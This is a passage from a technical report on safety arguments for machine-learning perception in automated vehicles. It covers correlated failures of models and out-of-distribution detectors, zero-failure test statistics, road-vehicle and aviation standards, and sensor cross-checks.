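The miss rate in the formula must be measured on frames where the model errs. Multiplying the model's error rate from one test by the detector's overall miss rate from another is correct only if the model and detector fail independently.

Suppose half of all glare is mild and half is severe. In mild glare, the model errs on 5% of frames and the detector raises no alarm on 20%. In severe glare, the figures are 35% and 90%. Averaged over all glare, the model errs on 20% of frames and the detector raises no alarm on 55%. Multiplying these averages gives an undetected error rate of 0.11. If the two fail independently within each half, the true rate is (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.9)/2 = 0.1625, nearly 50% higher, because both fail more often in severe glare.

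A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes both the perception model and its detector fail. A detector that uses the perception model's own features is especially vulnerable. A separate network avoids the shared weights, but it may have been trained on the same images and so have the same gaps, and it usually gets its input from the same camera. If glare has completely washed out a pedestrian, the image contains no information about the pedestrian for either network to use.

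*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* favours developing the monitor separately from the model, so that safety specialists can build it without the model developers' assumptions. Even then, the evaluator should count joint failures directly in each condition and compare their rate with the product of the two separate failure rates. A large gap suggests that the condition needs splitting or that the model and monitor share a weakness.

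### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a failure has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this chance smaller than 5% are hard to reconcile with a clean record, so the upper limit at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. If a detector catches all of 300 independent errors in glare, its miss rate there is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. Corrupted copies of a few scenes are not independent, so they count as far fewer trials than the number of copies. Collecting 300 errors can also take a long time, because at the clear-weather error rate of 0.001 it requires about 300,000 independent frames.

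Whole-system targets are much more demanding. Suppose a manufacturer sets a limit of one dangerous undetected error per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). Showing this by driving alone takes 3/10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours without a failure, or 1,000 cars driving 24 hours a day for 3.4 years. If one failure occurs, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n hours rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the test must cover 47 million hours. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the engineers retrain the model.

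*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that validating functions such as motorway driving may take more than 6.62 billion kilometres. Under the 3/n rule, driving that distance without a failure would put an upper limit on the failure rate of one per 2.2 billion kilometres. The paper's test vehicle records about 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre, so the drive would produce about 220 million terabytes of data.

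Splitting the target between the model and the detector takes just as much driving as before. If the model makes a dangerous error at most once in 10,000 hours and the detector misses at most one such error in 1,000, the product of the two rates meets the target. The first claim needs 30,000 hours without a dangerous error, and the second needs 3,000 dangerous errors, all caught. At one error per 10,000 hours, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours to encounter 3,000 of them.

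The split reduces the driving needed only if engineers can produce errors faster than they occur on the road, by corrupting images, running simulations or staging bad conditions on a test track. The argument then depends on whether the artificial errors resemble the real ones. Each of the two limits also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

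### From a vehicle-level limit to a requirement on the detector

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how a limit for the whole vehicle becomes a requirement for one component. The example is a camera system that recognises stop signs:

1. A vehicle safety analysis sets the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. Dividing by the number of signs along the way gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign.
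3. The architect works out how many frames must show the sign for the car to respond safely, and how far away the car has to be when it starts braking.
4. The resulting requirement is that the model detects a stop sign on the vehicle's path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

The last step can produce a requirement that no longer enforces the original limit. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or 58 frames at 10 frames a second. A model that misses 5% of frames at random will detect practically every sign in about 55 of those frames. A model that detects 19 signs perfectly and misses the 20th in every frame also meets the requirement, but on a route with 100 stop signs it would miss about five of them completely. The requirement should therefore also limit the share of signs missed in every frame.

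The figure from the worked example has the same problem. At 10 frames a second, a rate of 0.001885 per frame amounts to 68 undetected errors an hour. These might be isolated errors that the tracking software smooths over, or a single seven-second stretch in which the system misses a cyclist.

Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a false-positive rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". Y can be calculated from the failure-rate formula. If the safety case allows 0.0005 undetected errors per frame from glare, then m may be at most 0.0005/(0.01 × 0.2) = 0.25, so the detector has to catch 75% of the model's errors in glare. Detector A catches 40% and fails, while B catches 80% and passes. The requirement should also set a maximum computing time, because an alarm that arrives after the planner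 has acted is a miss. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer consider the worst case.

The pre-processing step in Hawkins's stop-sign system is a simple detector of this kind. It can reject images that are too dark or noisy or that show signs of camera damage, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. The use case sets figures for sign recognition but gives no required catch rate or permitted false-alarm rate for this step. Its overall argument is therefore incomplete in the conditions where rejection matters most.

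Detectors can also contribute to a safety case before the vehicle goes on the road. Hodge and colleagues follow them through the stages of development:

| Stage | Use of the detector | Contribution to the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| System specification | Engineers define which departures need an alarm and how the system responds | Requirements that reviewers can trace to hazards |
| Data management | Engineers look for gaps and for images that do not belong | Evidence that the data cover the ODD |
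| Learning and verification | Engineers look for regions where the model falls below a safety threshold | Evidence of the model's limits, or grounds for a narrower ODD |
| Operation | The detector raises alarms and records violations | Evidence that the original assumptions still hold |

Findings in the last stage can invalidate work from the earlier stages. If the detector shows that the inputs have shifted permanently, Hodge and colleagues want the engineers to return to the specification and update the ODD and the safety case, as well as retrain the model.

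### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but its abilities fall short, as when a working camera fails to show a pedestrian in glare. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The manufacturer must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable, and monitor for new ones after release. Corruption tests address the known scenarios directly, but they contribute to the argument about unknown scenarios only through held-out corruption families and similar tests.

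ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements specific to AI. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) is its first edition, from December of that year, and applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to build a claim that there is no unreasonable risk, according to ISO. Several of the requirements that Hawkins lists bear on detectors:

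- Developers have to identify safety requirements that support the measures for keeping the AI safe during operation.
- They have to report any part of the input space where the system does not meet its requirements, so that the rest of the vehicle can compensate.
- They have to justify the combination of measures they chose for reducing the risk from AI errors.
- Verification has to give confidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties.

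Under the second requirement, a table of miss rates by corruption and severity is useful even when the results are bad, because it shows where the vehicle needs another safeguard. *Creating trust in AI driven vehicles*, from the trade publication All About Industries, makes the related point about the standard that safety can't rest on a single metric or a final test report, and that the evidence should include runtime safeguards and operational monitoring.

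UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. It requires the manufacturer to address unknown hazards and to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case is false. For a corruption detector, one indicator might be the number of times per 1,000 hours that a driver takes over in fog before any alarm. This count would reveal misses that can't be identified from the detector's output alone.

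ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 don't set a maximum miss rate for a detector, so the manufacturer has to derive one and justify it.

### Guidance for aircraft

European guidance for aviation is more explicit about conditions. The current concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Issue 02, covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA presents it as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, read certification guidance as requiring that environmental conditions be supervised during operation and checked against the training distribution. Supervising the conditions resembles an ODD monitor, and checking them against the training distribution resembles an OOD detector. *CoDANN II*, an earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean, also treats OOD detection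 as part of the safety assessment.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that the guidance also requires applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD. The number of cases grows quickly with the number of features. Hawkins's stop-sign example has only six: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damage. These give up to 1,728 combinations. The example dataset of about 52,000 images would supply about 30 images for each, if spread evenly. Even 30 independent images without a failure would limit the error rate only to about 10%. Covering every combination of the six features would also provide no evidence about features left out of the list.

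According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's framework gives engineers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about the learned component.

EASA issued its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, and EASA intends to extend the framework to further areas of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains.

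### Cross-checks by other sensors

A safety case can rely less on any one detector if another sensor checks the perception model. The Connected Dependability Cage of Aslam and colleagues does this with two monitors. The function monitor compares the object lists of several perception models, such as one that uses a camera and one that uses lidar. It covers only a zone around the car that grows with speed and turns with the steering, because disagreements about distant objects would cause constant alarms. If the lists differ by more than a limit set in the hazard analysis, the monitor excludes the inconsistent model or triggers a safe response.

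The second monitor is an abnormal-input detector for camera images. When it raises an alarm, the car is supposed to switch to a fallback that doesn't use AI. The fallback groups lidar points into clusters and matches them to simple shapes, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. In one scene, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera model labelled it a truck, the lidar model did not recognise a vehicle, and the function monitor stopped the car. In another, a person lay in the road, and the car stopped after the anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture. After the team retrained the model on the recording, the monitor no longer raised an alarm in this second scene.

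The tests show that the parts work together on a real car, but they provide no rates for a safety case. Aslam and colleagues describe the tests as qualitative, tested each monitor separately, and have not yet validated the switch to the fallback. The design calls for a majority of perception models to confirm each object, but the test car had only two models, so a disagreement between them couldn't show which was right. The lack of alarms after retraining is also weak evidence, because the model had just learned that scene and the next person lying in the road may look different.

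More generally, a check for inconsistency needs enough correct outputs to expose the wrong ones, as Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman point out in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*. Suppose that in dense fog the camera misses 5% of the relevant objects and the lidar misses 4%. If these misses were independent, both sensors would miss 0.2% of the objects. If the camera also misses half of the objects that the lidar misses, both miss 2%, ten times as many. Neither model detects those objects, so the function monitor raises no alarm. The fallback doesn't solve this, since it uses the same lidar.

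Cross-checks are also limited to certain tasks. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes them as powerful for tasks that involve geometry, such as finding objects or segmenting a scene, but unsuited to purely semantic tasks. For example, a lidar can confirm that a sign is there but not which speed limit it shows.

### The dispute over giving detectors credit

Supporters of detectors regard them as a form of fault tolerance. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* argues that engineers can't completely specify a learned model or test it over its whole operational design domain, so some faults will remain after development and must be contained during operation. The survey predicts that monitors will become an important tool for certification. It cites an aircraft taxiing experiment in which a combination of four monitors prevented every runway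 departure that the network would have caused in the test data. Yatbaz and colleagues also think an additional monitor is necessary, because training data are unlikely to cover every case.

However, the same survey cites a benchmark in which most monitors based on OOD detection produced many false positives and many false negatives when judged against the model's actual errors. The runway-detection results described earlier were similar. In the worked example, a detector would have to catch 99.97% of the model's errors to reduce them from 0.00397 per frame to one per million frames. Hodge and colleagues warn that 99% accuracy does not guarantee safety, and that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

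False alarms alone can use up the safety target. Suppose a car makes one needless emergency stop every 100 hours, and one such stop in 100,000 causes a serious crash. That is 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, which equals the limit assumed earlier and leaves no allowance for crashes caused by missed detections.

The objection defeats a safety case that needs the detector to catch nearly every error, but it is much weaker against one that claims only the measured reduction. Detector A catches 40% of the model's errors in glare, so the safety case can count on at most 40%, minus a margin for sampling error and for differences between software-generated and real glare. If the total risk is still too high, the manufacturer has to improve the model, add another safeguard or narrow the ODD.

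A detector that is too unreliable to control the brakes may still be useful for collecting evidence. Aslam and colleagues have their monitors record sensor data with every alarm. Engineers could set a low threshold for recording, where a false alarm uses only storage and some reviewing time, and a higher one for slowing the car. The recordings would also improve estimates of how often rare conditions occur.

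Glare is the largest term in the example, and part of the protection against it need not use the image. The time and the car's position and heading are enough to calculate when the sun will be low and straight ahead. A rule that hands over control or reduces speed at those times still works when the camera fails, though it would cause needless interventions on cloudy days and would not cover headlights or reflections from a wet road.
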